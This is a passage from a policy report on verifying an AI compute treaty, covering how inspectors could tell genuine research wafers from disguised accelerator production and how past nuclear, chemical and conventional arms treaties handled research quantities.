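Engineers run experiments to compare wafers processed in different ways, so some wafers in the lot should differ on purpose. In a lot of 25, for example, five might get the standard etch and the other 20, in groups of five, might get shorter or longer ones. Many experimental wafers are short-loop wafers, which go through only part of the manufacturing process. Their masks often print test structures instead of a product. These are simple lines, contacts and transistors that engineers can measure quickly. Experimental wafers also spend much longer on measuring machines than product wafers do.

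Every wafer in a production lot gets the same treatment, and staff measure only a few of them. A fab that runs one identical full-flow lot after another with an accelerator's masks is probably making accelerators. Repeated lots are especially suspicious at a research centre such as CEA-Leti, where a lot usually leaves once it is ready for industrial manufacturing, according to Loriferne and colleagues.

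The number of repeats is a weaker clue for large dies. Suppose engineers want to know whether a change to the process improves yield. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the number of dies they need for each version is about

*n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²*

where *p* is the yield and *d* is the difference they hope to detect. (The 15.7 gives them an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of seeing one that isn't there.) At a yield of 49 percent, detecting a gain of ten percentage points takes 392 dies, or about six wafers of H100-sized dies for each version. Detecting a gain of three points takes about 4,360 dies, or 69 wafers for each version. An honest comparison of two versions could therefore use 138 wafers, between five and six lots. Engineers can often get by with fewer if they measure test structures instead, but an inspector could not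 assume that five similar lots were a fraud.

A cheat could also imitate an experiment by varying something harmless from wafer to wafer, and even a real experiment can yield mostly working chips, as corner lots do. These differences are therefore most useful for deciding which lots to follow first.

### Mask orders and exposure counts

The earliest outside evidence of a run may be a mask order. A mask maker knows who ordered a set, when, and how many plates it contained. But the largest chipmakers make most of their advanced masks themselves, so the order may appear only in their own records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, lists masks, scanners and high-purity silicon wafers among the supplies that a treaty could control at source.

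Design software offers an even earlier check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes working with the three main companies that sell it (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) and with the foundries, which give designers the data they need for each manufacturing process. The proposal is meant to catch banned improvements in AI chips, but inspectors could use the same cooperation to learn, months before the masks existed, that somebody was designing an accelerator. Neither check shows how many wafers the fab will print.

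To detect a production run disguised as research, inspectors need the scanners' records. A scanner reads a barcode on each mask before using it, and fab software can log how many wafers each mask has printed. The barcode identifies the mask but not the pattern on it, so inspectors would have to compare the pattern with the declared design at least once, perhaps on the fab's own mask inspection machine.

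Exposure counts then set a limit that is hard to argue with. A working chip needs every layer, so

*finished wafers ≤ the lowest number of wafers exposed for any layer in the mask set*

Suppose the five masks in a set have printed 212, 204, 219, 201 and 208 wafers (the numbers are invented). At most 201 wafers, the lowest count, can have come out complete. If the account lists only 25 finished wafers from that set, up to 176 others must be in process or in scrap, and inspectors can ask to see them. Reprinting a layer after a mistake only raises a count, so the limit still holds. If the fab has two copies of a mask, inspectors add their counts.

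This check needs only mask numbers, layer numbers and wafer counts, which disclose little about the process. It also suits a research cleanroom, which has few scanners to watch. Short-loop experiments there leave very uneven wafer counts across layers, with zero for many of them. An operator could evade the check by using an undeclared copy of a mask or a scanner whose log the inspectors never see.

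Totals for a whole scanner are much less useful. In September 2026, Intel announced that its newest type of scanner had processed more than a million wafers. That figure combined machine testing, research and production, so nobody could tell from it how many wafers carried a product.

Checking for signs of heavy mask use, such as duplicate masks or contamination, would also miss a small cheat. Fabs that make a product in volume often order duplicate masks, which *Duplicate Reticles Management System* (Kyaw, Taylor and Fakhoury) describes as a source of extra capacity and insurance against damage. *A reticle quality management strategy in wafer fabs* (Bhattacharyya, Son and colleagues, 2004) describes a haze of crystals that grows on masks during production, which fabs have to catch before it ruins chips. For masks used in extreme ultraviolet scanners, *Mask Contamination* (Chen) cites a target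 of one new particle per 10,000 wafers, or about a week's work.

At that rate, a lot of 25 wafers occupies the scanner for about 25 minutes per layer. The twelve lots that could supply a very large training run need only five hours per layer and use up 3 percent of the 10,000 wafers. Cheating on this scale needs no duplicate masks and might never trigger an extra inspection.

### Lot histories and electrical tests

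The manufacturing execution system records every split and merger of each lot. In a genuine experiment, the lot should split where the engineers planned, and the resulting groups should then go through different steps. If the lot never splits, or if every group goes through the same steps, inspectors have a reason to doubt the stated purpose.

Inspectors could tell from lot numbers, dates and step names whether a lot was split into groups that went through different steps. But two groups may go through the same step with different settings, and inspectors cannot see that without the recipe, which is the part a fab most wants to protect. In a research cleanroom such as CEA-Leti's, the software can miss small test splits, so a lot with no recorded split may still have been used for an experiment.

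The electrical tests run on a wafer show whether its makers wanted working chips. Process engineers can learn a lot from test structures, but anyone who plans to use an accelerator has to find out which dies work. Testing them requires a test program written for that design and a probe card, a plate of fine needles that match the chip's contacts. Inspectors would ask for the number of passing dies on each wafer and could leave the detailed measurements with the fab. If a research cleanroom that develops processes had a probe card for an AI accelerator, its managers would have to explain why.

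The results also expose false scrap. Suppose a wafer has 40 passing dies and the fab records it as scrap the next day. There may be a good reason, such as a crack, but inspectors can ask to see the wafer.

A cheat could skip the tests and package every die. At 40 usable dies per wafer, about 500 of the 1,500 dies in a lot would be unusable. The 80-gigabyte H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the cheat would need 7,500 stacks instead of 5,000, which would make the run easier to notice at packaging.

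### Cutting and scrap

Once a wafer is cut, the account has to list dies instead of wafers. Wafers are often cut at a packaging plant, so inspectors can compare those that left the fab with those that reached the saw. For this they need serial numbers, dates and the number of dies recovered. Researchers also break wafers to examine them from the side, so a research cleanroom would have to account for fragments. A whole 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so weighing a box of fragments gives a rough check on how many wafers went into it. Blank silicon weighs the same, so inspectors would also have to look at the pieces.

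A wafer recorded as scrap may still exist. TSMC has developed a way to turn scrap wafers into dummy dies, blank pieces of silicon that strengthen the packages of AI chips and similar processors. Staff and suppliers screen, grind and clean the wafers, then inspect the result. In December 2025, TSMC expected three of its advanced packaging plants to use these dies, with a total benefit of NT$746 million.

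The programme has sound commercial and environmental reasons, but it also lets wafers that a fab has written off travel lawfully towards the plants that package accelerators. If inspectors see a declared scrap wafer only as it leaves the fab, they cannot tell whether it will go to the grinding machine next.

Each scrapped wafer should stay in the account until an inspector has watched its circuits being ground off, either in person or on footage from a camera that the inspectors trust. The silicon can still become a dummy die afterwards. Watching the grinding proves that the wafer can't supply chips, and it requires access to the grinding room but not to the fab. The same check works equally well for research wafers. The draft agreement's rule on destroying broken chips also bans the resale of their parts unless the Coalition Technical Body authorises it. A version for wafers would need to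 permit recycling like TSMC's.

### Memory and packaging

The last check before an accelerator is complete happens outside the fab, at the packaging plant, where inspectors could compare the numbers of dies and memory stacks that arrive with the number of finished chips that leave. If 1,000 accelerators with five stacks each are missing from the account, 5,000 stacks should be missing too. Inspectors could use this check on a research cleanroom without entering it, because its chips need the same memory as any others.

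The comparison has to be very accurate. If a plant packages 100,000 accelerators a year and uses 500,000 stacks, an error of 1 percent is 5,000 stacks, which is enough for one lot. A plant that loses a few percent of its stacks to faulty packaging could hide several lots unless it keeps the failures for inspectors to count.

Some AI accelerators don't use high-bandwidth memory. Intel's Crescent Island, a chip for running trained models, has 160 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, a cheaper type, according to TweakTown's *Intel Crescent Island PCB leak gives us our first look*. Samples were due in late 2026. A treaty that relied on tracking high-bandwidth memory would miss this chip, so inspectors also need to count large dies at ordinary packaging plants.

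After packaging, the accelerators from one lot would be hard to find. Together they need only about 1 megawatt of power, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites may miss data centres below 10 megawatts.

### Engineering samples on the open market

Sample chips sometimes leak. Police in Taiwan arrested four engineers for selling Intel test processors on eBay and seized 178 processors worth about $82,500, according to TechSpot's *Engineers arrested for selling sample CPUs on eBay*. The engineers worked for a manufacturer that used Intel's chips. CRN's *Taiwanese Engineers Arrested For Selling Intel Chips On eBay*, citing the police statement, reported that they admitted selling at least 500 since 2009.

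Intel only lends its engineering samples, which remain its property, and recipients agree to keep them confidential. Partridge still found 97 listings for Intel samples and 11 for samples from its rival AMD in *Identifying Intel Engineering Samples*.

AI chips have also turned up. A private buyer who ordered a different Intel chip seems to have received an engineering sample of Arctic Sound, a data-centre processor that Intel cancelled before it went on sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's long-lost data center prototype 'Arctic Sound' Xe-HP multi-tile GPU surfaces*. The sample had 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

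Versions of Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, that never appeared in the company's catalogue have gone on sale in China. They had 124 working processor blocks instead of the usual 108, and some had 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Sellers asked $18,000 to $19,800 for the 96-gigabyte version. Tom's Hardware, in *Enhanced Nvidia A100 GPUs appear in China's second-hand market*, could not establish whether they were escaped engineering samples or a special order for one customer. A special order is plausible, because Nvidia seems to have supplied A100s with unusual amounts of memory to European computing centres. Lockwood's notes on supercomputers list 96-gigabyte chips in one called Alps.

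The most recent case shows how inspectors could trace a sample. In August 2026, a seller in Shenzhen offered two unreleased Qualcomm phone processors, apparently taken off a test board, and claimed to have more in bulk. In *Qualcomm's next flagship chip is being sold online before it's even announced*, Notebookcheck inferred from their lot codes that TSMC made both chips and that two packaging plants, in South Korea and Japan, finished them in late December 2025 and early January 2026, though it could not confirm how the codes work. An inspector with the manufacturer's records could look up the lot and ask who had received the samples.

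None of these cases shows a fab diverting accelerators. Where the source is known, the chips were diverted from a company that had received them legitimately, after the fab's wafer account would have closed. The quantities are small for chipmaking, but the 500 or more processors that the engineers in Taiwan sold are about half the number of accelerators in one lot. The draft agreement would require 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer of AI chips. If this requirement applied to samples, each shipment would have a named recipient, and inspectors could later ask that recipient to show them the chips.

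### An innocent lot that looks guilty

Suppose a company orders one qualification lot of 25 wafers to test the endurance of a new accelerator chip. The lot never splits, and all 25 wafers go through the full route with the final masks, so the count for every layer rises by 25. Electrical tests find 1,000 usable dies, and the packaging plant then uses 5,000 memory stacks. Every check so far gives the same result as it would for a small production run.

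The company has a good reason to want so many chips. To show with 90 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent fail under some stress, engineers have to test 230 chips without a failure, because 0.99²³⁰ is just under 0.1. Testing for three stresses, such as prolonged heat, repeated heating and cooling, and humidity, takes 690 chips. Suppose another 200 go to customers for evaluation and the last 110 go into a storeroom.

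The record of where each finished chip went shows whether the run was research or production. The mask order, lot history and exposure counts could be identical in both cases. The test laboratory should have serial numbers, dates and results for 690 chips, and since endurance tests can last for weeks, inspectors can visit while the chips are still in the chambers. They can ask the customers about the 200 and count the 110 themselves. If the laboratory can show them only 100 chips, 590 are missing.

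An accelerator that survives 1,000 hours of testing in a hot chamber still works, so a cheat could install it in a computer after the inspectors leave. The account therefore has to track test chips until someone destroys them or moves them to a declared data centre.

Early production lots raise the same alarm. Waiting to see whether a real product follows takes too long, and a product launch doesn't show what happened to the first thousand chips. Notebookcheck reports that the first of the leaked Qualcomm chips was packaged in late December 2025 and that device makers could get samples from 3 February 2026. The company's launch event was due to start on 22 September, nearly nine months after packaging.

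False alarms would be common. The model fab from the earlier calculation runs about 8,000 full-flow research wafers a year, or 320 full lots. Assuming a quarter of those lots use accelerator masks, inspectors would have 80 suspicious lots a year. Even if 12 of them were part of a secret programme, the other 68 would be innocent.

Inspectors could follow all 80 lots to the end, but Ansari, who rates physical inspection as ready to use now, notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Random checks would probably catch a large programme but miss a single diverted lot. If inspectors chose ten of the 80 lots at random and always recognised a diverted lot when they followed it, they would have an 82 percent chance of catching at least one of the twelve, but only a 12.5 percent chance if the cheat had diverted just one.

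### Protecting process secrets

Fabs have strong reasons to keep inspectors away from their experiments. A split table shows which problem the engineers are working on and which solutions they are considering, and the yields show how far they have got. In 2025, after a leak involving TSMC's 2-nanometre process, industry sources told Taiwan's Commercial Times that research staff's data on improving yield could greatly speed up a competitor's mass production, though no single setting would let a rival copy a whole production line (reported in TrendForce, 2025).

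The objection is hard to dismiss because deliberate differences between wafers are both the best evidence of a real experiment and what the fab most wants to hide. Under a treaty between the United States and China, inspectors might come from the country whose chipmakers would gain most from the data.

One way to protect sensitive information is managed access, in which the host covers equipment and limits what inspectors can see but still has to answer their question. The draft agreement already takes this approach to AI training. Inspectors may examine code and data under supervision, with a log of what they open, but may not remove any data or storage devices. At a fab, they could view mask numbers, wafer counts and lot histories on a screen at the site, with the recipe settings hidden.

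If inspectors needed to know whether the settings differed between wafers, software could make the comparison. Scher suggests automated reviews of AI companies' code that report only findings relevant to compliance. A similar program could compare two recipes and report whether they differ, without disclosing either. Scher notes that it is hard to prove to outsiders that the right review happens every time, and the same would be true here. The program could also count differences too small to matter, so both sides would have to agree on which differences count.

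A fab could also commit to a record without revealing it by giving the inspectors a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. If a lot later looked suspicious, the fab would show the inspectors only that record, and they would check that it gave the same hash. Scher describes a signed ledger of this kind for software. For wafers, the fab should submit a hash of each experiment's plan before the lot starts, so that nobody can invent a purpose for it afterwards.

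A short record can be guessed from its hash. A lot has at most 25 wafers, so anyone could hash every number from 1 to 25 and see which one matched. The fab can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. Hashing cannot stop a fab from writing a false record, so inspectors still have to compare the opened records with masks, wafers and chips.

The least intrusive option is to count what comes out of the cleanroom without inspecting inside it. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which allowed continuous monitoring at the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years. Inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile.

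Accelerators are much easier to carry. A thousand bare dies the size of an H100's, cut from wafers of standard thickness, weigh about 1.5 kilograms and would fit in a backpack. Inspectors would have to check people and parcels as well as lorries, and identify what they found. Die size is a rough first test, because few research samples are close to 800 square millimetres. Exit counts suit a research cleanroom better than a busy production fab, where thousands of lawful wafers may leave every week, but they would miss chips that the owner packaged and used on site.

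Ansari argues that hardware for verifying treaties should be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves signs, because making it tamper-proof is unrealistic. The same standard would be reasonable for a storeroom of held wafers or test chips. A seal need not keep a determined government out if inspectors can tell that someone has opened the door.

Employees could also expose a disguised run without disclosing any recipes. Some of the people who order the masks, test the dies and package the chips may realise that the experiment has no results. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking claims about chip production. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for rewards. It offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Employees of a state-backed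 fab would take a much greater risk than most corporate whistleblowers, and Scher suggests offering asylum to them and their families.

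## How have other treaties treated research quantities?

Treaties on conventional, nuclear and chemical weapons have all had to leave room for research. They have exempted it from the count, capped it, required governments to declare it, or allowed it on condition that nothing dangerous accumulates. Most treaties combine two or more of these approaches.

### Research tanks

The simplest exemption is in the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), which limited the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters of 22 countries in NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks in Europe. Article III excludes from the count anything a country uses only for research and development.

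A country can't exempt as many tanks as it likes. *Article III*, an analysis of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists' website, gives the example of a country that had kept about 50 tanks for research for years before it signed. If it then tried to exempt 500, the claim could be inconsistent with its "normal practices", which the treaty would forbid. A country also has to prove that an exception applies to anything it wants to leave out of the count.

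This rule works if other countries know the earlier number. It would be harder to apply to chipmakers, which do not publish counts of their experimental wafers. It is also slow, because a country has to explain an unusually high number only if it reports one in more than two annual exchanges in a row and another member asks.

Exemptions can also cause disputes about ownership. The Soviet Union argued that tanks belonging to its naval infantry, coastal defence and civil defence forces should not count towards the limits. According to FAS, this delayed ratification for several months, until the Soviet Union agreed to stay within the limits with those tanks included.

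The count depended on governments continuing to exchange figures. Russia suspended the treaty on 12 December 2007, and the British Ministry of Defence (2014) still had no Russian data more than six years later.

### Small amounts of nuclear material

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their accounts of uranium, plutonium and thorium. These checks are called safeguards. The IAEA's model for the agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, is better known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 37, a country can ask the agency to exempt up to:

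- 1 kilogram of "special fissionable material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium, including depleted uranium with more than 0.5 percent uranium-235
- 20 tonnes of uranium more depleted than that
- 20 tonnes of thorium

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share from the natural 0.7 percent. The more enriched the uranium, the more of the 1-kilogram allowance it uses up:

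*at 20 percent enrichment or more: weight × enrichment*

*below 20 percent: weight × 5 × enrichment²*

Both formulas give the same result at 20 percent enrichment. A country could exempt about 1.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, 5 kilograms at 20 percent or 125 kilograms at 4 percent. It could not exempt all three amounts, because each would use the whole shared allowance.

The IAEA's working figures for the material needed to make one bomb are 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The 1-kilogram plutonium exemption is an eighth of that amount. The 10-tonne natural uranium exemption contains about 71 kilograms of uranium-235, well above the 25-kilogram figure, but a country would have to enrich it first. The drafters allowed much larger quantities of material that still needed a lot of processing before it could be used in a bomb.

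These limits apply to a whole country at any one time, so ten laboratories cannot each exempt a kilogram of plutonium. Paragraph 36 adds a few narrow exemptions, such as gram quantities of fissionable material in measuring instruments.

Under paragraph 38, a country that wants to process or store exempted material together with safeguarded material has to arrange for safeguards to apply to the exempted material again. Otherwise, a laboratory could keep an exempted kilogram of plutonium beside 20 safeguarded kilograms, lose a kilogram, and tell inspectors that the missing one was exempt.

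The main weakness was that inspectors could see almost nothing of the material after they exempted it. In *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) found that the model agreement gave the IAEA neither information about small research quantities nor access to them. They think some such limits were essential in 1970 to make the system affordable, but that the technical case for them weakened as enrichment and plutonium processing became cheaper and easier.

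### Iraq's hidden programme

The weakness became hard to ignore in 1991, when a secret nuclear weapons programme was discovered in Iraq. The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq's declared facilities under a safeguards agreement. Some of the secret work had taken place at the same sites, in buildings next to those that inspectors visited.

Inspectors normally had access only to agreed points inside declared facilities. Under the standard arrangements, a government did not have to submit a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could almost finish an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA. The IAEA closed most of that gap in 1992 by requiring design information earlier.

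The broader lesson was that the IAEA had concentrated on whether a country's declarations were correct and paid too little attention to whether they were complete. Rosenthal and colleagues write that Iraq and other cases showed that even small-scale research could be an important sign of a hidden programme. Some of the most useful signs involve no nuclear material. Engineers developing a centrifuge, for example, normally make rotors and test them mechanically before putting any uranium inside.

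In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a second agreement for countries to sign, the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, usually called the Additional Protocol. It requires a government to give the location and a general description of any research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling waste) that it funds, authorises, controls or commissions, even if the research involves no nuclear material. For other research, the government must make "every reasonable effort" to report work on enrichment, on reprocessing spent fuel and on processing certain wastes.

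The protocol also partly closes the gap left by the old exemptions. A government must now declare the quantity, use and location of material exempted under paragraph 37, and inspectors can ask to see it, though the material is still outside normal safeguards.

Declaring research takes much less work than accounting for material. A government submits its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol taking effect and updates it by 15 May each year. Inspectors visit selected sites or follow up on a question or inconsistency, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. They do not systematically check every entry. If a government cannot give them access to a research site that has no nuclear material, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their questions another way.

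This is a sensible compromise, but accepting it is voluntary. Rosenthal and colleagues report that in March 2009, Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico each had more than one nuclear facility and had not adopted the protocol.

### South Korea's secret experiments

South Korea's safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published in *The Text of the Agreement of 31 October 1975* (1976), contains the same exemptions as the model agreement. Scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute later used exempted uranium in the first stages of work that led to undeclared enrichment.

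South Korean scientists were developing a method that vaporises metal and uses finely tuned lasers to give an electric charge to the atoms of one isotope, so that charged plates can collect them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000. The scientists first evaporated depleted uranium that had been exempted from safeguards. They then studied how uranium responds to light, using more exempted material and some imported natural uranium metal.

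In 2000, South Korean scientists produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, starting with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal that the country had made but never declared. The average enrichment was about 10 percent, although South Korea reported levels of up to 77 percent.

The research had a plausible civilian setting. About 14 scientists took part in the uranium experiments, within a larger project to separate isotopes of other metals. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* gives the original purpose as separating gadolinium-157, which absorbs neutrons. The IAEA found that the South Korean institute was reusing some of the dismantled equipment in the non-nuclear project. The Nautilus paper also suggests that the South Korean institute thought it could hide the uranium work because the amount was so small, but this is speculation about motive.

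The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. The country's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. Inspectors visited in March but could not take environmental samples, and officials still maintained that the laser research used no nuclear material. The government disclosed the enrichment on 23 August, in connection with its first declaration under the protocol. It said it had learned of the experiments only in June. In an announcement, the IAEA (2004) repeated South Korea's account that the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge.

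The investigation covered three other undeclared activities too.

| Activity | Date | Quantity | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of uranium oxide used, with almost no enrichment | IAEA questions based on open sources |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in 2.5 kg of irradiated uranium | Particles in IAEA samples |
| Uranium metal production | 1980s | About 154 kg | IAEA visits in 2004 |
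| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 mg of enriched uranium | South Korea's disclosure in August 2004 |

The plutonium experiment is the closest parallel to a false entry in a wafer account. Scientists dissolved a small fuel assembly in April and May 1982, but South Korea's inventory of 31 May still listed it as being in the reactor. The following year, the government reported that the assembly had been discarded without ever being irradiated. In 1997, inspectors found two tiny particles that were inconsistent with that report. South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment until March 2004, after a second set of samples had confirmed the finding.

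The IAEA could not confirm how much uranium metal South Korea had made, because in 1994 South Korea had dismantled the laboratories that made it. South Korea stated that it had made 154 kilograms. Inspectors verified the 133 kilograms that remained, and the laser experiments had used 3.5 kilograms as feedstock. The IAEA was still examining the relatively high losses that South Korea reported.

The agency concluded that South Korea had repeatedly failed to report nuclear material and the design of its facilities. It found the quantities insignificant but considered the nature of the work and the failure to report it "a matter of serious concern". It had no indication that the experiments were continuing. In November 2004, the agency's board agreed that the case was serious, according to the chair's conclusion (IAEA 2004).

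The Additional Protocol's role in these discoveries is hard to judge. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, notes that the disclosure followed the protocol's ratification and that such protocols require governments to declare much more of their nuclear work. The timing suggests that preparing the declaration helped reveal the laser experiments. But inspectors were already asking about the laser centre, and the plutonium case began with their samples.

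The scientists used undeclared metal for the enrichment, so the exemption did not cover it. The IAEA also held that South Korea should have reported the exempted uranium used in the earlier experiments. Still, for several years the exemption gave inspectors little reason to ask what the laboratory was doing with the exempted uranium.

### Nerve agents and the vessels that make them

The Chemical Weapons Convention caps research quantities more precisely. Its strictest rules are for Schedule 1, a list of chemicals that includes nerve agents such as sarin. Countries may make or keep Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Protective work includes testing gas masks and detectors.

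The limits are in Part VI of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

| Place | Permitted purpose | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four | Within the national limit of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
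| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

The national limit of 1 tonne applies both to the amount a country has at any time and to the amount it acquires in a year. A country therefore cannot build up a large stock by making a permitted amount every year. It must also be able to justify the types and quantities it keeps, even if they are well below a tonne.

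The limits on equipment are unusual. At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may be larger than 100 litres, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. The combined volume of vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres, so a country could have five of the largest size.

Inspectors check the vessels on their first visit, before they have any production records to examine. The equipment limit does not guarantee that the facility stays below a tonne. If each litre of vessel capacity yielded 100 grams of product per batch (an invented figure), a full set could make 50 kilograms at a time and reach a tonne after twenty batches. But the facility would have to run those batches one after another while inspectors and their instruments monitored it.

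A country also has to state its plans in advance. It sends inspectors a technical description and equipment list at least 180 days before a new facility opens. Each year it declares what the facility made, used and stored. At least 90 days before the next year begins, it declares what the facility expects to make and why. Inspectors can then compare what the facility did with its stated purpose. At the facilities with a 10-kilogram limit, they also check whether the quantities fit the need.

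The lowest tier is fully exempt from declaration and inspection, and the exemption applies to each laboratory separately. A hundred laboratories could each make 99 grams in a year, or 9.9 kilograms in all, without declaring any of it. The national limit and the need for a justification would still apply, but inspectors might not know that the chemicals existed. The wording also omits a laboratory that makes exactly 100 grams, because the exemption covers less than 100 grams and the higher tier starts above 100.

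Protective research does not get this exemption, so a military laboratory must use a declared facility to make even a gram for testing gas masks. The distinction is sensible because such a laboratory may already have the staff and knowledge to develop weapons.

The convention also makes a small allowance for saxitoxin, a poison with medical uses. Countries normally have to notify inspectors 30 days before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad. For 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use, they can give notice as late as the time of transfer, so hospitals avoid the delay and the transfer is still recorded.

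The tiers also stayed in place when the list of chemicals changed. In 2019, member countries expanded Schedule 1 for the first time, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, according to the *Declarations Handbook* (2022) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. An OPCW note (2020) confirmed that the existing rules in Part VI would apply to these additions. Parties to a treaty on AI chips could likewise update its list of covered chips without renegotiating every limit.

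### Centrifuge research that accumulates nothing

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers allowed some research on condition that Iran did not keep the product. For ten years, *Annex I* of the deal (published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service) let Iran test only four advanced types of centrifuge with uranium and required that its enrichment research not "accumulate enriched uranium".

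A centrifuge spins uranium gas and separates it into an enriched stream and a depleted one. Suppose a test starts with gas containing 100 grams of natural uranium, including 0.711 grams of uranium-235. The machine might divide this into 50 grams at 0.900 percent uranium-235 and 50 grams at 0.522 percent (the split is invented). Engineers can measure both streams to learn how well the machine works. If they then mix the streams, they have 100 grams at 0.711 percent again.

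For the two most advanced of the four types, the deal required Iran to recombine the streams through welded pipes, arranged so that nobody could draw off either one. The IAEA would check the pipes, so inspectors could verify a physical arrangement without deciding what each experiment was for.

The deal also limited the number of machines. Iran could test up to ten IR-4 centrifuges together but only a single IR-5. It could expand its IR-6 and IR-8 tests to groups of 30 machines after eight and a half years. By comparison, its main enrichment plant could run 5,060 older machines. All tests with uranium had to take place at one pilot plant.

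Other research needed approval or was off limits. Iran could model new centrifuges on a computer, but for ten years it needed permission from a joint commission of the parties to build a prototype for mechanical testing. For 15 years, it could not do research on reprocessing spent fuel. Its shielded chambers for handling radioactive material also had to be smaller than 6 cubic metres, unless the commission approved a larger one. This is similar to the limit on chemical reaction vessels.

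These rules were much stricter than those for most countries, because they applied to one country whose intentions the other parties distrusted. They also depended on the deal surviving, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran later stopped observing the limits.

### How well the comparison fits wafers

Past treaties could tolerate research partly because the usual quantities were far too small for a weapon. South Korea's enriched uranium contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the IAEA's figure for one bomb. A hundred grams of a nerve agent could kill many people, but it is one ten-thousandth of the tonne that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country keep. The 50 research tanks in the FAS example are 0.25 percent of one group's limit.

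By contrast, a single wafer with 40 usable accelerator dies holds two and a half times the draft AI agreement's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster. A treaty writer who copied the exemption for laboratory samples could therefore exempt more computing power than the main limit allows.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the risk from a wafer, because monitoring begins at sixteen chips, far fewer than a dangerous AI system would need. The earlier estimate for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days was 11,700 chips. One wafer would supply 0.3 percent of them, and a full lot 8.5 percent. The plutonium exemption allows somewhat more, an eighth (12.5 percent) of the amount needed for a bomb.

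But the draft also bans most training above 10²⁴ operations, and the chips from one wafer could reach that in about 290 days, then start another run. The danger from a wafer therefore depends on time as well as quantity, whereas South Korea's 200 milligrams could never have made a bomb, however long they were kept.

Research also uses up chemicals, whereas an accelerator that passes its tests can work for years, so an annual limit alone would let a country accumulate more chips every year. The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne national limit, which applies to both the total stock and the amount added each year, is a better model than its yearly limit on small laboratories.

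Nuclear experiments can also leave evidence that lasts for years. In South Korea, particles exposed one 15 years after it took place. A wafer leaves no comparable trace outside the fab, so inspectors would depend much more on mask records, packaging records and the chips themselves.

The nuclear practice of declaring research that involves no nuclear material is also less useful here. Few laboratories have an innocent reason to develop uranium centrifuges, so inspectors learn a good deal from a declaration of that work. But every advanced fab runs short-loop wafers, so inspectors would learn little from a list of them about whether the fab was hiding accelerators.

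## Should a compute treaty exempt, cap or declare research wafers?

A treaty should make fabs declare their research wafers, but declarations are of little use unless inspectors also check which designs the wafers carry and where any accelerators made from them go. An exemption is safe only for wafers that cannot yield chips. A cap is much more useful on finished accelerators than on wafers.

The model fab is a fair test of each rule. It runs 24,000 research wafers a year, of which about 8,000 are full-flow and about 2,000 (80 lots) carry accelerator designs. Suppose twelve of the 80 lots secretly supply the 12,000 accelerators for a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations.

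### Exempting research wafers

An exemption would take almost no work to administer. Inspectors would stay out of the research cleanroom, and the fab would never have to show them a recipe or a yield figure. Supporters of an exemption would not need to trust the fab, because any accelerators hidden among the research wafers would still need memory and packaging. If each chip uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, 12,000 chips need 60,000 stacks. That is 12 percent of the annual use of a packaging plant that goes through 500,000 stacks a year, which is too much to pass for a counting error.

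Supporters could also argue that inspectors have larger diversions of chips to worry about. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, nearly forty times as many as the twelve lots would supply. Smugglers diverted those chips after they left the fab.

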